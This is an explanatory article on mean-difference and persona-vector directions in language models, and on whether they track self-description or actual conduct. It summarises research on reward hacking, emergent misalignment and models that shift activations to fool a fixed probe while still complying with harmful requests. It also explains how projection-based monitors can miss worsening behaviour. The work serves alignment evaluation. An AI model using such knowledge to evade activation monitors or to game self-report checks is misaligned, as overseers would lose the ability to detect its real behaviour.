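# Mean-difference directions in alignment evaluation: how they are derived and whether they track behaviour

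## What the direction is and what it is asked to measure

A mean-difference direction is a list of numbers that researchers compute from a language model to detect or change a trait such as honesty, malice or appetite for risk. They run the model on a contrast set, which consists of one group of texts that show the trait and another group that do not. They record the model's internal state on each text, average the states within each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of internal states, pointing from the texts without the trait towards the texts with it. Researchers can measure how far the model's state lies in that direction, or push the state that way and observe what the model does. Both uses appeal to people who test AI systems for alignment (whether a system acts as its developers and users intend), because both work with the model's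 internal state and not only its words. But a direction computed from texts about a trait may capture how the model talks about the trait, especially how it describes itself, without capturing how it acts.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) used four small models with between 26 and 36 layers. At every token position the model has a vector, an ordered list of numbers. GPT-2-XL, one of the models tested in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), uses 1,600 numbers per position, and larger models use several thousand. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back, producing a running sum that all later layers use. Researchers call this sum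 the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. A sentence of 20 tokens in a model of 28 layers therefore has 560 activations, each identified by its layer and position.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, which Akar adopts as a working assumption, a model represents a trait as a direction, so moving an activation along that direction strengthens the trait and moving it back weakens the trait. The idea is older than today's language models. In the word vectors of the 2010s, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". It remains a hypothesis for traits as broad as honesty. Subtracting one average activation from another yields a direction whether or not the model has a single internal feature that corresponds to the trait.

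The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation reaches along it. To compute it, one scales the direction to length one, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products (the dot product). For example, with two entries per vector, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 onto the direction (1, 0). In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat whether it would rather have a small cake now or a larger one later. They then compared the activation at each token of the answer with a direction for short-sighted choice. The words in which the model chose the later cake scored negative, and the words "just a small one now" scored positive. They take such values to show how much of a behaviour is "present" in a token. But the model mentioned the small cake only to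 turn it down, so here the positive score reflected the phrase's topic rather than the model's decision.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after both are scaled to length one, so it compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. It reports a cosine of 0.35 between a vector for hacking and a vector for declining to hack, so the vectors for these opposed choices had a good deal in common. Ignoring length matters because activations grow longer from layer to layer, roughly exponentially according to work that Panickssery and colleagues cite. A raw projection of 10 at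 a late layer may therefore reflect a weaker match to the direction than a projection of 3 at an early one.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while a model continued a sentence that began "I hate you because". This changed the continuation from an insult to a declaration of love. Adding 10 units along a direction raises the projection on it by exactly 10 at that layer. It also changes the projection on any other direction by 10 times the cosine between the two, so a cosine of 0.35 gives a change of 3.5.

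Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the axes of a *d*-dimensional space so that the first direction lies along one of them, the cosine between the two directions is the second direction's entry on that axis. The squares of the second direction's *d* entries add up to one, and the axes are all equivalent, so each square averages 1/*d*. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√*d*, which is 0.025 in GPT-2-XL, where *d* is 1,600. A cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1 would occur there about once in 16,000 draws.

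A cosine that looks small by everyday standards can be well above chance, and a push in a random direction hardly changes the score on any direction chosen in advance. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the overlap between its directions with the average for random ones. But a cosine well above chance is only evidence that two directions have something in common, which need not be the trait. Two contrast sets that share a question format, for example, can give overlapping directions even if the traits are unrelated.

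### A short history

The method in its present form dates from 2023. In August, Turner and colleagues published activation addition, which takes a single pair of prompts and subtracts the activations of one from those of the other. In October, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named the wider field and divided it into reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and control, which alters it. They mostly found their directions by principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most, and listed the difference between group averages as an alternative. In December, Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs instead of one and averaged the differences to reduce noise. They called this contrastive activation addition and tried it on seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear)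 and refusal. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which automated the procedure for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their pipeline needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It prompts the model to show the trait and to avoid it, then takes the difference between the average activations over the two sets of responses.

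### Self-report and behaviour

Self-report is what a model says about its own traits, values or likely actions. Behaviour is what it does when someone gives it a task or a request, scored without asking it about itself. Appetite for risk, for example, can be measured either way. DOSPERT, a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people, measures how willing respondents say they are to engage in various risky activities. The Columbia Card Task, also made for people, is a game in which the player decides how many cards to turn over, risking a loss for a reward. Kocielnik and colleagues showed that steering can make a model call itself cautious on the questionnaire and then take the risky option in the card game, turning over card after card.

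A model's questionnaire answers and its responses in a full task are both text produced by the same weights, but they differ in what the tester asks for and what the scorer counts. Testers like questionnaires because they can ask the model how it would act and treat the reply as a prediction, instead of building a full task.

Much of what researchers label behaviour is self-report under the definition above. In one multiple-choice item that Panickssery and colleagues print, from a set on corrigibility (readiness to accept correction), the model has to say whether it consents to a proposed change that would make it speak more slang. Nobody carries out the change, so a "yes" is only a statement about it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used persona vectors to audit 53 traits in two open models. They found that all nine traits for work as an autonomous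 agent, such as resourcefulness, were strongly present without any steering. Their sample question for resourcefulness describes a teammate who has stopped work close to a deadline and ends "How would you proceed?" The answer is a plan, which the model may or may not follow when working with real files.

### Score, intervention, training target

A direction becomes an evaluation target when researchers use it, or the projection of a model's activations onto it, as a stand-in for the trait itself. Researchers have used the projection to score models, intervened along the direction during tests, and trained models to raise or lower the projection.

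The simplest use of a direction is to read a model's score along it. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector by scoring each token at each layer while a model answered questions. They found more activity along their dishonesty direction when the model denied having killed someone than when it admitted to copying homework. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* scores each token at layer 35 as a model works, and considers whether a brief spike gives better warning of a hack than a high average. Scores can also help vet training data. *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that persona vectors can identify texts that will give a model an unwanted trait if it is fine-tuned (trained further) on them.

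The meaning of the score depends on what the model is doing when its activations are read. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracks projections across training stages, taking them at the end of a prompt that asks the model to assess a ready-made solution. The solution stays fixed so that the score does not simply detect whichever exploit the model has just written. This is a sensible precaution, but the resulting score is about how the model assesses solutions and does not establish what it does when it has to write one.

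If the direction tracks only how a model describes itself, the score fails without any visible sign. Training a model to describe itself more modestly would lower the score without changing its behaviour, and a model whose behaviour got worse would still pass if its self-description stayed the same. A correlation between projections and behaviour across a mixed set of prompts is not enough to show that the direction tracks behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports such a correlation between projections and the size of a model's wagers, but it was weak within matched pairs of prompts.

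Testers can instead add the direction while the test runs. In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used 17 datasets to steer on bias, harmful output and hallucination (unsupported claims), and measured the effects on ten other behaviours they had not targeted. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) proposes honesty steering for audits before release, to reveal behaviours learned in training that would otherwise stay hidden. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that if small changes to a model's activations cannot trigger an unwanted behaviour, that could be a stronger guarantee of safety.

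Intervening on a direction gives better evidence than reading a score from it. Zou and colleagues argue that reading shows only that activations and a trait are correlated, while intervention tests for a cause. But an intervention shows only that the direction affects the outputs the test scores. A direction that affects only self-description will make the model sound franker in an interview without changing its work on a task. An auditor who sees no misconduct on the task under steering has therefore learned nothing, and may be wrongly reassured. If the test instead consists of questions about the model itself, steering will improve the answers and the alignment score without changing the model's conduct. Siu and colleagues also warn that a direction may fit accidental patterns in the data and so inflate results without giving real control of the behaviour.

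Training can also take the direction as its goal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is the clearest case. It trains a model using signals from probes, small classifiers that read activations. The simplest probe is a projection plus a constant, though it was fitted as a classifier rather than by subtracting averages. With a fixed probe, the model soon shifted its activations to the side that training rewarded and went on complying with harmful requests. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. With a probe updated after every training step, harmful compliance fell substantially, and in a separate experiment honesty improved. The updates used labels of finished responses as harmful or harmless, honest or dishonest, so the probe kept tracking behaviour. If the labels had come from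 the model's self-descriptions, the updated probe would presumably have tracked those instead.

Another way to train with a direction is preventative steering. Engineers add a persona vector during fine-tuning, so that the weights don't have to change to produce the trait, and remove the vector afterwards. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested what else this changes. They found that a hallucination vector affected refusal more than hallucination. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination stayed at 70% or above on all three models they tried. The fine-tuning data had already eroded refusal, so the vector may have been repairing that damage, and each figure comes from a single run.

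The sign of a steering intervention can also be misleading. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Deleting a persona direction from the activations throughout a light fine-tuning run lowered the rate of this behaviour from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when a random direction was deleted instead. But in a full fine-tuning run from related work, steering away from the persona raised the rate of harmful behaviour from about 24% to about 51%. This would fit the logic of preventative steering in reverse, since the weights may learn to compensate for what the steering removes.

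If a direction tracks only how a model describes itself, training on it improves that self-description, but nothing in the objective targets the model's behaviour. Because the same training moves both the projection and the questionnaire scores to the desired result, their agreement is no longer evidence of how the model will act.

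## How a mean-difference direction is computed

Whether a direction tracks how a model describes itself or how it behaves depends largely on choices researchers make while computing it. Most of these choices concern which texts to use and where in the model to read them, and they come before the arithmetic, which is only two averages, a subtraction and a division.

### Writing the contrast set

Many researchers build the contrast set from multiple-choice questions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed directions from 36 such sets, each with 1,000 questions about one behaviour. In the set on short-sighted choice, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun turned it into two texts that differ only in the last token. The positive text ends with the letter for taking the 10 dollars, and the negative text ends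 with the letter for waiting. Braun supplied both answers, so the model makes no choice.

Another of the 36 sets concerns willingness to manipulate people. Its sample question quotes the statement "I will clearly communicate my true motives and intentions" and asks whether the model would say it. The positive answer is "No", so a direction from this set compares text that rejects a self-description with text that accepts it, and neither text contains manipulation.

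Other contrast sets use whole sentences. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of the Big Five personality traits. The two sentences in each pair, one high and one low on the trait, are matched in length, topic and structure to stop those features from producing the mean difference.

Persona vectors are computed from text that the model itself writes. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, followed the full method to build an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B. Starting from a one-sentence description of altruistic responses, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 50 moral dilemmas. They combined each dilemma with five prefixes that encourage altruism and five that discourage it, which gave 500 prompts. A third model rated every response from 0 to 100 for altruism, and Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the encouraged response scored at least 50 and the discouraged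 one scored less. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, also used five encouraging and five discouraging prefixes, with 20 questions for each of 50 behaviours, such as sycophancy and talking like a pirate. *PERSONA* (2026) automates the writing of prompts, questions and scoring rubrics, and reports that the resulting vectors still work well when a small open model writes the prompts.

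The rating step removes responses in which the model ignored its instruction. But the rater sees only text, so a response passes if it sounds altruistic. According to Sun and Zhang's description, responses should "emphasize benefiting other people", and the model does this by discussing dilemmas, without giving anything up. They had to run separate games about dividing money to find out whether the vector also affects how much the model gives.

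The direction also depends on whether the texts attribute the trait to the model or to someone else. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) extracts one vector from "I am X" texts, in which the model shows a trait, and another from "You are X" texts, in which the model answers a user who shows it. Sun and Zhang built one vector for the model's own altruism and another for the altruism it expects from others. Steering with the second vector changed the model's predictions about other players more than steering with the first did.

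### Choosing where to read

Researchers next run the model on every text. For persona vectors, the model first generates the responses, and researchers then run it again on the finished text. The method uses a single vector per text, so they must choose a layer and a token position.

Most researchers choose a layer near the middle of the model. Braun used layer 13 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat, following earlier work. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a layer about halfway through the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose a layer at 44% of the depth in advance, then checked ten depths in three models. Concept detection at their layer scored within 0.004 of the best layer's score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

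Researchers agree less about where steering works best. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, Sun and Zhang chose layer 20 because its effects were stable and easy to interpret. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, chose layer 13 for the same model, near the middle of the range where steering reliably changed the target behaviour. Both teams chose their layer by how steering changed the model's responses. The best layer for changing how a response sounds may not be the best for changing what the model does, so a tester interested in actions would have to repeat the search with a score for actions.

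Researchers must also choose a token position. Contrastive activation addition uses the activation at the answer letter. Braun points out that the model uses this activation to produce the next token, which is probably a closing bracket. The text already contains the answer by then. The activation at the last token of the prompt comes just before the model answers, but using it requires the two prompts to differ in something other than the answer letter, such as by giving opposite instructions.

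The right token position can depend on small formatting details. Akar computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests and read it at the last prompt token in Gemma and Llama, but at the fifth token from the end in Qwen3, because Qwen3's chat template inserts an empty reasoning block before the answer.

Persona vectors are computed from activations averaged over all the tokens of a response. *SYNC* (2026) justifies this by arguing that a persona shows in the response as a whole rather than in any one token. Averaging also gives long and short responses equal weight. But in most responses, only a few tokens state a decision and the rest explain it. In the games that Sun and Zhang ran, the model names a sum of money and then briefly justifies it. They scored these responses by projecting the average over all tokens, which includes far more tokens from the justification than from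 the sum.

These choices can change the direction a great deal. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) computed directions from the same questions in seven formats. The formats varied in whether the text already contained the answer, whether an instruction came first and whether five worked examples came first. The cosine between two directions for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Even 0.07 is above chance in a model with 4,096 dimensions, but it means the two directions are 86 degrees apart, or nearly perpendicular. Directions from all seven formats shifted the model's answers the intended way on average, and none clearly outperformed the others.

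Braun suggests that the seven directions are different linear approximations to one nonlinear representation. The directions could also capture different things that each happen to influence a choice between two answer tokens. In either case, two researchers can find different directions for the same trait that both work.

### Averaging, subtracting and scaling

Write *m*₊ for the average activation over the positive group and *m*₋ for the average over the negative group. The mean-difference direction is

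*v* = (*m*₊ − *m*₋) / |*m*₊ − *m*₋|

where the bars stand for the length of the vector. With paired texts, it makes no difference whether one subtracts within each pair and then averages, or averages each group and then subtracts. The sum of the differences equals the difference of the sums. Shuffling the partners after recording the activations therefore leaves *v* unchanged. Pairing helps when researchers write the texts, since partners that share a topic keep the topic balanced between the groups.

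*SYNC* describes the subtraction as a way to cancel what the two responses to a prompt have in common. The subtraction leaves everything that differs consistently between the groups, including any shortcut in the wording.

To find out how many pairs are enough, Braun computed a reference direction from 500 pairs and measured its cosine similarity with directions from random subsets. For most of the 36 behaviours, the similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs, which raises the agreement somewhat. When an instruction preceded the question and the text contained no ready-made answer, ten pairs were enough to pass 0.95 for most behaviours. A stable direction means that more texts of the same kind would give the same result, so a flaw shared by all the texts would not make the direction less stable.

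Dividing *m*₊ − *m*₋ by its length discards information, because the length depends on both how large the individual differences are and how well they agree. Two differences of length 1 average to a vector of length 1 if they point the same way, 0.71 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they point in opposite directions. In Braun's data, the individual differences were typically about twice as long as their average vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest.

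*Persona Non Grata* normalises its directions, while *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* stores them at their original length. Sun and Zhang project activations onto the unnormalised vector, so a trait with a longer vector gets larger scores for that reason alone.

*Persona Non Grata* obtains a direction for low conscientiousness by reversing the sign of the direction for high conscientiousness. This assumes that the two ends of a trait lie on one line. Sun and Zhang have some evidence against this assumption for altruism. Prefixes that encouraged self-interest gave projections much like those with no prefix. The unprompted model may already be selfish, but Sun and Zhang also consider the possibility that selfishness has its own axis.

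### Choosing the strength

The direction can now be used for scoring, but steering also needs a strength, the multiple of the direction to add. Braun keeps the original length and mostly uses a multiplier of 1, which moves the average negative activation onto the average positive one. Ong and colleagues start from a unit vector and multiply it by a factor that evens out differences in scale between layers. Sadeghi and Becker multiply the unit vector by the length of the activation, so a strength of 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as the activation. A strength of 1 therefore means something different in each of these works.

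Steering strength is limited by how far the quality of the text can fall. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1 score the responses. Expression of the trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence fell throughout the range. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 across all their steering trials, compared with about 88 when they asked the model to play the part. Directions computed from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before the quality collapsed. Ong and colleagues avoid the problem by finding the widest range of strengths that leaves the text intact for each behaviour and testing only within that range.

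Sun and Zhang tested strengths from −5 to 5 but concentrated on the range from −3 to 3. Outside that range, the model used grandiose language, sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and gave reasons that did not match its final choice. At high strengths, damage to the model can therefore cause a mismatch between what it says and what it does. The mismatch is evidence about what the direction encodes only if the responses are still coherent.

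Sadeghi and Becker control for damage directly by measuring how much a push changes the model's next-token predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences, then comparing directions at strengths that cause equal change. Otherwise, a direction could appear to steer better only because it disturbs the model more. They caution that equal disturbance on neutral text does not guarantee equal disturbance on the task.

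### Variants under one name

The methods in common use differ in which texts they compare, where they read and how they combine the readings.

| Method | Texts | Where it reads | How it obtains the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | One pair of prompts | Residual stream at one layer | Subtraction |
| Contrastive activation addition | Many pairs, often hundreds | Residual stream at one token, often the answer letter | Average of the differences |
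| Persona vectors | The model's responses under opposite instructions | Residual stream, averaged over the response | Difference between the group averages |
| Inference-time intervention | True and false answers to questions | Outputs of individual attention heads | Mean difference within selected heads |
| Representation engineering | Pairs that differ in one concept | Activations at each layer, usually at the last token | First principal component of the differences |

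Inference-time intervention shifts activations in selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions. As Akar describes it, the method trains a classifier on each head to tell true answers from false ones and keeps the heads whose classifiers do best. It then shifts the activations in those heads along the mean difference between activations for true and false answers.

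The principal-component variant can give a different direction from the same pairs. Suppose four pairs have the differences (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), which points along the first axis. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts this average, leaving only 1 or −1 on the second axis. The first component therefore points along the second axis and misses the shift that the pairs share. Reversing the subtraction in one pair of each kind changes the differences to (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1). These average to zero and vary most along the first axis, so the first component now lies along the original mean difference. Its sign is still arbitrary, so the researcher must use the labels to decide which end is positive.

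People often use "difference of means" loosely for all these methods. For example, Sun and Zhang describe their persona vectors as products of contrastive activation addition, although they average activations over whole responses and contrastive activation addition reads them at a single token. The arithmetic is the same, but Braun and colleagues tested seven formats and found that it can give nearly perpendicular directions when applied to different activations, so a finding about one variant may not hold for another.

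### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how a correct calculation can produce a misleading score. The model's activations have only three entries. The first records how reckless the model says it is, the second how recklessly it acts, and the third how informal its style is. Zero in each entry is the midpoint between the two groups. The entries of real activations don't have labels like these.

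A researcher asks the model to play a reckless character and then a careful one. The responses differ mainly in how the character describes itself, and the group averages differ by (4, 0.5, 1). This vector has length √(16 + 0.25 + 1), or about 4.15, and dividing by that length gives a unit direction of about (0.96, 0.12, 0.24).

In a new response at (3, −1, 0), the model boasts of taking risks but acts cautiously. Its projection is 0.96 × 3 − 0.12 × 1, or about 2.8. In another new response, at (−1, 3, 0), the model describes itself modestly but acts recklessly. Its projection is −0.96 × 1 + 0.12 × 3, or about −0.6. The score therefore wrongly ranks the cautious response as more reckless than the reckless one. The cautious response even scores above the reckless group's average of about 2.1.

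Steering has the same bias. Raising conduct by one unit requires a strength of about 8.3, which also raises self-description by 8 units. If the text becomes incoherent at a strength of 5, no usable setting will change conduct much. Yet the direction's cosine with the conduct axis is 0.12, which would be well above chance in a space as large as that of GPT-2-XL.

If both groups in the contrast set described themselves in the same way, the difference would be (0, 0.5, 1) and the unit direction about (0, 0.45, 0.89). The boastful response would score −0.4 and the modest one 1.3, which is the right order. Style would still have twice the weight of conduct, so a casual tone could reverse the ranking again.

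### How the direction differs from a trained classifier

A classifier trained on the same activations also yields a direction, and people often use the two interchangeably. The mean difference uses only the centres of the groups. A classifier also takes account of how the activations spread around those centres. The covariance matrix *S* describes this spread by listing how much each entry varies within a group and how the entries vary together. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, the direction that separates them best is

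*w* = *S*⁻¹(*m*₊ − *m*₋)

which is Fisher's linear discriminant. If every entry varies equally and independently of the others, *w* points the same way as the mean difference. Otherwise the two usually diverge.

Suppose that activations have two entries and the group means differ by (1, 0). Within each group, each entry has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the entries is 0.8. Along the mean difference, the group means are 1 standard deviation apart. The matrix *S* has the rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and multiplying (1, 0) by its inverse gives a vector along (1, −0.8). Projected onto this vector, the group means still differ by 1, but the variance within each group is 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The standard deviation is therefore 0.6, and the means are 1/0.6, or about 1.67, standard deviations apart. The mean difference would correctly rank a random pair of texts, one from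 each group, 76% of the time, and the classifier would do so 88% of the time.

The second entry has the same average in both groups, so it is useless by itself. But it rises and falls with the noise in the first entry, so subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first removes much of that noise.

This helps detection but can harm steering. Pushing an activation along (1, −0.8) lowers its second entry, although that entry is no lower on average in positive texts than in negative ones. A push from the negative mean that raises the first entry by 1 ends 1.33 standard deviations from the positive mean, allowing for the correlation. The same increase along the mean difference ends exactly on the positive mean. Sadeghi and Becker explain the contrast using Haufe and colleagues' distinction between a filter, which extracts a signal from data, and a pattern, which is the change the signal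 makes in the data. A classifier's direction is a filter, and multiplying it by the covariance gives the pattern. In the example, *S* times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which lies along the mean difference.

For a real model with 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has more than eight million distinct entries, and researchers usually have only hundreds or thousands of texts to estimate it from. The estimated matrix then has no inverse, so researchers usually add a constant λ to each variance before inverting. In the example, λ = 1 gives a direction along (1, −0.4) and a separation of 1.39. As λ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference, so varying λ moves continuously between the two methods.

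Sadeghi and Becker tested that range on truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, comparing all directions at an equal disturbance of neutral text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was either the one that detected best or one closer to the mean difference. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for detection and steering matched.

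A classifier trained on the same contrast set may correct the error in the three-axis example, depending on how the entries vary within each group. If all three vary equally and independently, the classifier's direction is the same as the mean difference and gives the same faulty ranking. If self-description has a within-group variance of 16 and the other entries have a variance of 1, the classifier divides the first difference by 16 and points along (0.25, 0.5, 1). The boastful but cautious response then scores 0.25 and the modest but reckless one 1.25, before normalisation, which is the right order. This correction requires a contrast set with modest responses in the reckless group and boastful ones in the careful group. Texts from a model told to play a character may contain few of either.

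In practice, the two methods agree more closely for some traits than for others. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives conditions under which the discriminant and the mean difference nearly coincide, then uses one to study the other. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares the mean difference with logistic regression, a common classifier that finds its direction by repeated adjustment. For compassion, the average cosine over layers was 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 on Llama but 0.80 on Qwen, where the honest and dishonest groups overlapped more. In the two-entry example above, the cosine is 0.78. Logistic regression also supplies a threshold between the groups, which a mean-difference direction lacks unless the researcher adds one, such as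 the midpoint between the averages.

Braun compared the methods on all 36 datasets by how well each direction separated the groups, not by the angle between the directions. As in the example, he measured separation as the distance between the group means in standard deviations. Datasets that separated well along the mean difference also tended to separate well along the logistic regression direction, and this correlation was statistically significant. He found no significant correlation between separation along the mean difference and separation along Fisher's discriminant.

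The separation along the discriminant may reflect overfitting more than any property of the behaviour. That would be a simpler explanation than Braun's, which is that the groups have a complex shape. He trained the classifiers on 1,000 activations per dataset and measured the separation on the same 1,000. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always split 1,000 points perfectly, even if the labels are random. A comparison on texts held back from training would be needed to tell how much of the separation is due to overfitting.

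## What a mean difference can identify in theory

Subtracting one group's average from the other's leaves every attribute that differs on average between the groups. If the examples are self-descriptions, this includes how the speaker describes itself. Whether that makes the direction a poor measure of conduct depends on how the model represents self-description and conduct, which we can't determine from the subtraction alone.

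### The mean difference as a sum

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) assumes the linear representation hypothesis and writes an activation as a weighted sum of concept vectors. One example compares "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". The descriptive adjective, the colour and the texture change, while the shape and the object stay the same. Subtracting one activation from the other therefore leaves a sum of three concept vectors.

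Averages follow the same rule. Suppose each attribute *k* is either present in a text or absent, and its presence adds a vector *a*ₖ to the activation. If the attribute occurs in a share *p*ₖ of the positive texts and a share *q*ₖ of the negative ones, then

*m*₊ − *m*₋ = Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ) *a*ₖ

An attribute drops out of the mean difference only if it is equally common in both groups. Suppose all the positive texts in a contrast set show reckless conduct and none of the negative ones do, so recklessness has a weight of 1. If 90% of the positive texts and 10% of the negative ones are boastful, boastfulness has a weight of 0.8. If its vector is four times as long as the one for recklessness, boastfulness contributes 3.2 times as much to the direction.

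*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same constant vector. The mean difference then recovers that vector exactly. But if the positive activations differ from their partners in both recklessness and boastfulness, the constant vector is the sum of the two differences, and the mean difference does not separate them.

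Adding more pairs reduces the sampling noise but doesn't change the weight of 0.8 on boastfulness. The length of the noise falls roughly as 1/√*N* for *N* independent pairs, so going from 100 pairs to 10,000 cuts it by a factor of ten. Braun and colleagues found that directions from different random draws of 200 to 500 samples in one format had cosines above 0.99 with each other, but directions from different formats still differed greatly.

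In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound. They took ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench, sorted the instructions into five topics and built two sets of equal size. One set kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single topic. On the skewed set, the mean-based direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so 72% of its squared length lay along the topic. Its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, on a scale from 0 to 2. When they subtracted the topic component, the score rose to 0.583, so the topic probably accounts for the whole loss.

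That repair needs labels for the confound. Xenos and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need them, and it reached 0.543. The method keeps the directions along which the target concept's activations vary more than those of other concepts, and discards the rest. Applied to a recklessness direction, it could remove first-person phrasing if the texts for other traits used the same phrasing. But claims to be reckless would occur mostly in the recklessness texts, so the method would tend to keep them.

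### The self-description argument

Mean-difference directions may encode self-description, because many contrast sets consist of trait descriptions, persona prompts or multiple-choice statements about what the model would say or prefer. The groups in such sets differ mainly in how they characterise the speaker, so the mean difference may contain little of what drives the model's actions.

Researchers can build contrast sets from conduct, though many don't. Kocielnik and colleagues quote the texts behind nine directions for risk-taking, and five of the nine rest on descriptions of a kind of person. One of these descriptions is of somebody who "seeks thrills and adventure", and another lists personality adjectives such as "outgoing" without mentioning risk. Two of the nine directions use no written descriptions and instead group card-game boards by how many cards the model itself would turn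 over.

Contrastive activation addition has relied heavily on multiple-choice datasets that Perez and colleagues had a language model write in 2022. Some of the items quoted earlier from these datasets fit the argument better than others. The manipulation item fits best, because its answers only accept or reject a self-description. The answers to the corrigibility item state an attitude, although in a real exchange giving consent would also be an act. The answers to the item about taking money now or later are choices and don't describe the speaker at all, so "self-description" would be a loose term for the resulting direction.

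Yes-or-no items can also add agreement to the direction as an attribute. If "Yes" is the positive answer to 60% of the items and the negative answer to the other 40%, agreement has a weight of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in the direction. An even split reduces this weight to zero.

The argument's premises show that the method does not guarantee a component for the model's conduct, but they do not show that the component is missing. A text in which someone claims to be reckless may also activate whatever the model uses when it takes risks, and the mean difference would then include that component. For some traits, such as hallucination, flattery and formality, the text is itself the behaviour, so a model that invents a citation under a prompt encouraging hallucination has hallucinated. The argument is strongest for traits like recklessness or altruism, where the conduct of interest is a decision in a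 task and the contrast set contains only talk about the trait.

### If one representation serves both

A good reply to the argument is that the confound would do no harm if a model used a single internal quantity *r* for recklessness both to answer questions about itself and to choose actions. A contrast set made entirely of self-descriptions would then identify the direction of *r*. *Persona vectors*, a summary of the work that introduced the method, presents the vectors as directions underlying traits such as evil and sycophancy, and reports that they can be used to monitor a model's personality during use and to predict how training will change it.

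This reply holds only if the model has a shared representation of self-description and conduct. A correlation between the two in the contrast set is not enough. Suppose the model represents them as perpendicular unit vectors, and the two attributes always change together in the texts. The mean difference is then the sum of the two vectors. Steering along it changes both attributes, so an intervention would look as successful as it would with a shared representation. Projection scores would still mislead, because a boastful but cautious response at (2, 0) and a modest but reckless one at (0, 2) would both score 1.41.

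Kocielnik and colleagues cite some support for the reply. Models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking, so training on conduct can change self-description. But a direction built from descriptions also requires self-description to influence conduct, and the fine-tuning may have created a link that the original model lacked or had only weakly.

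### Three accounts of a gap

Kocielnik and colleagues give three possible explanations for why a model's self-report and behaviour differ. The model may compute them from separate representations. It may have one representation but read it out differently when it writes a rating and when it chooses an action. Or the difference may be an artefact of the tests, because a questionnaire and a card game may never put the model into comparable internal states.

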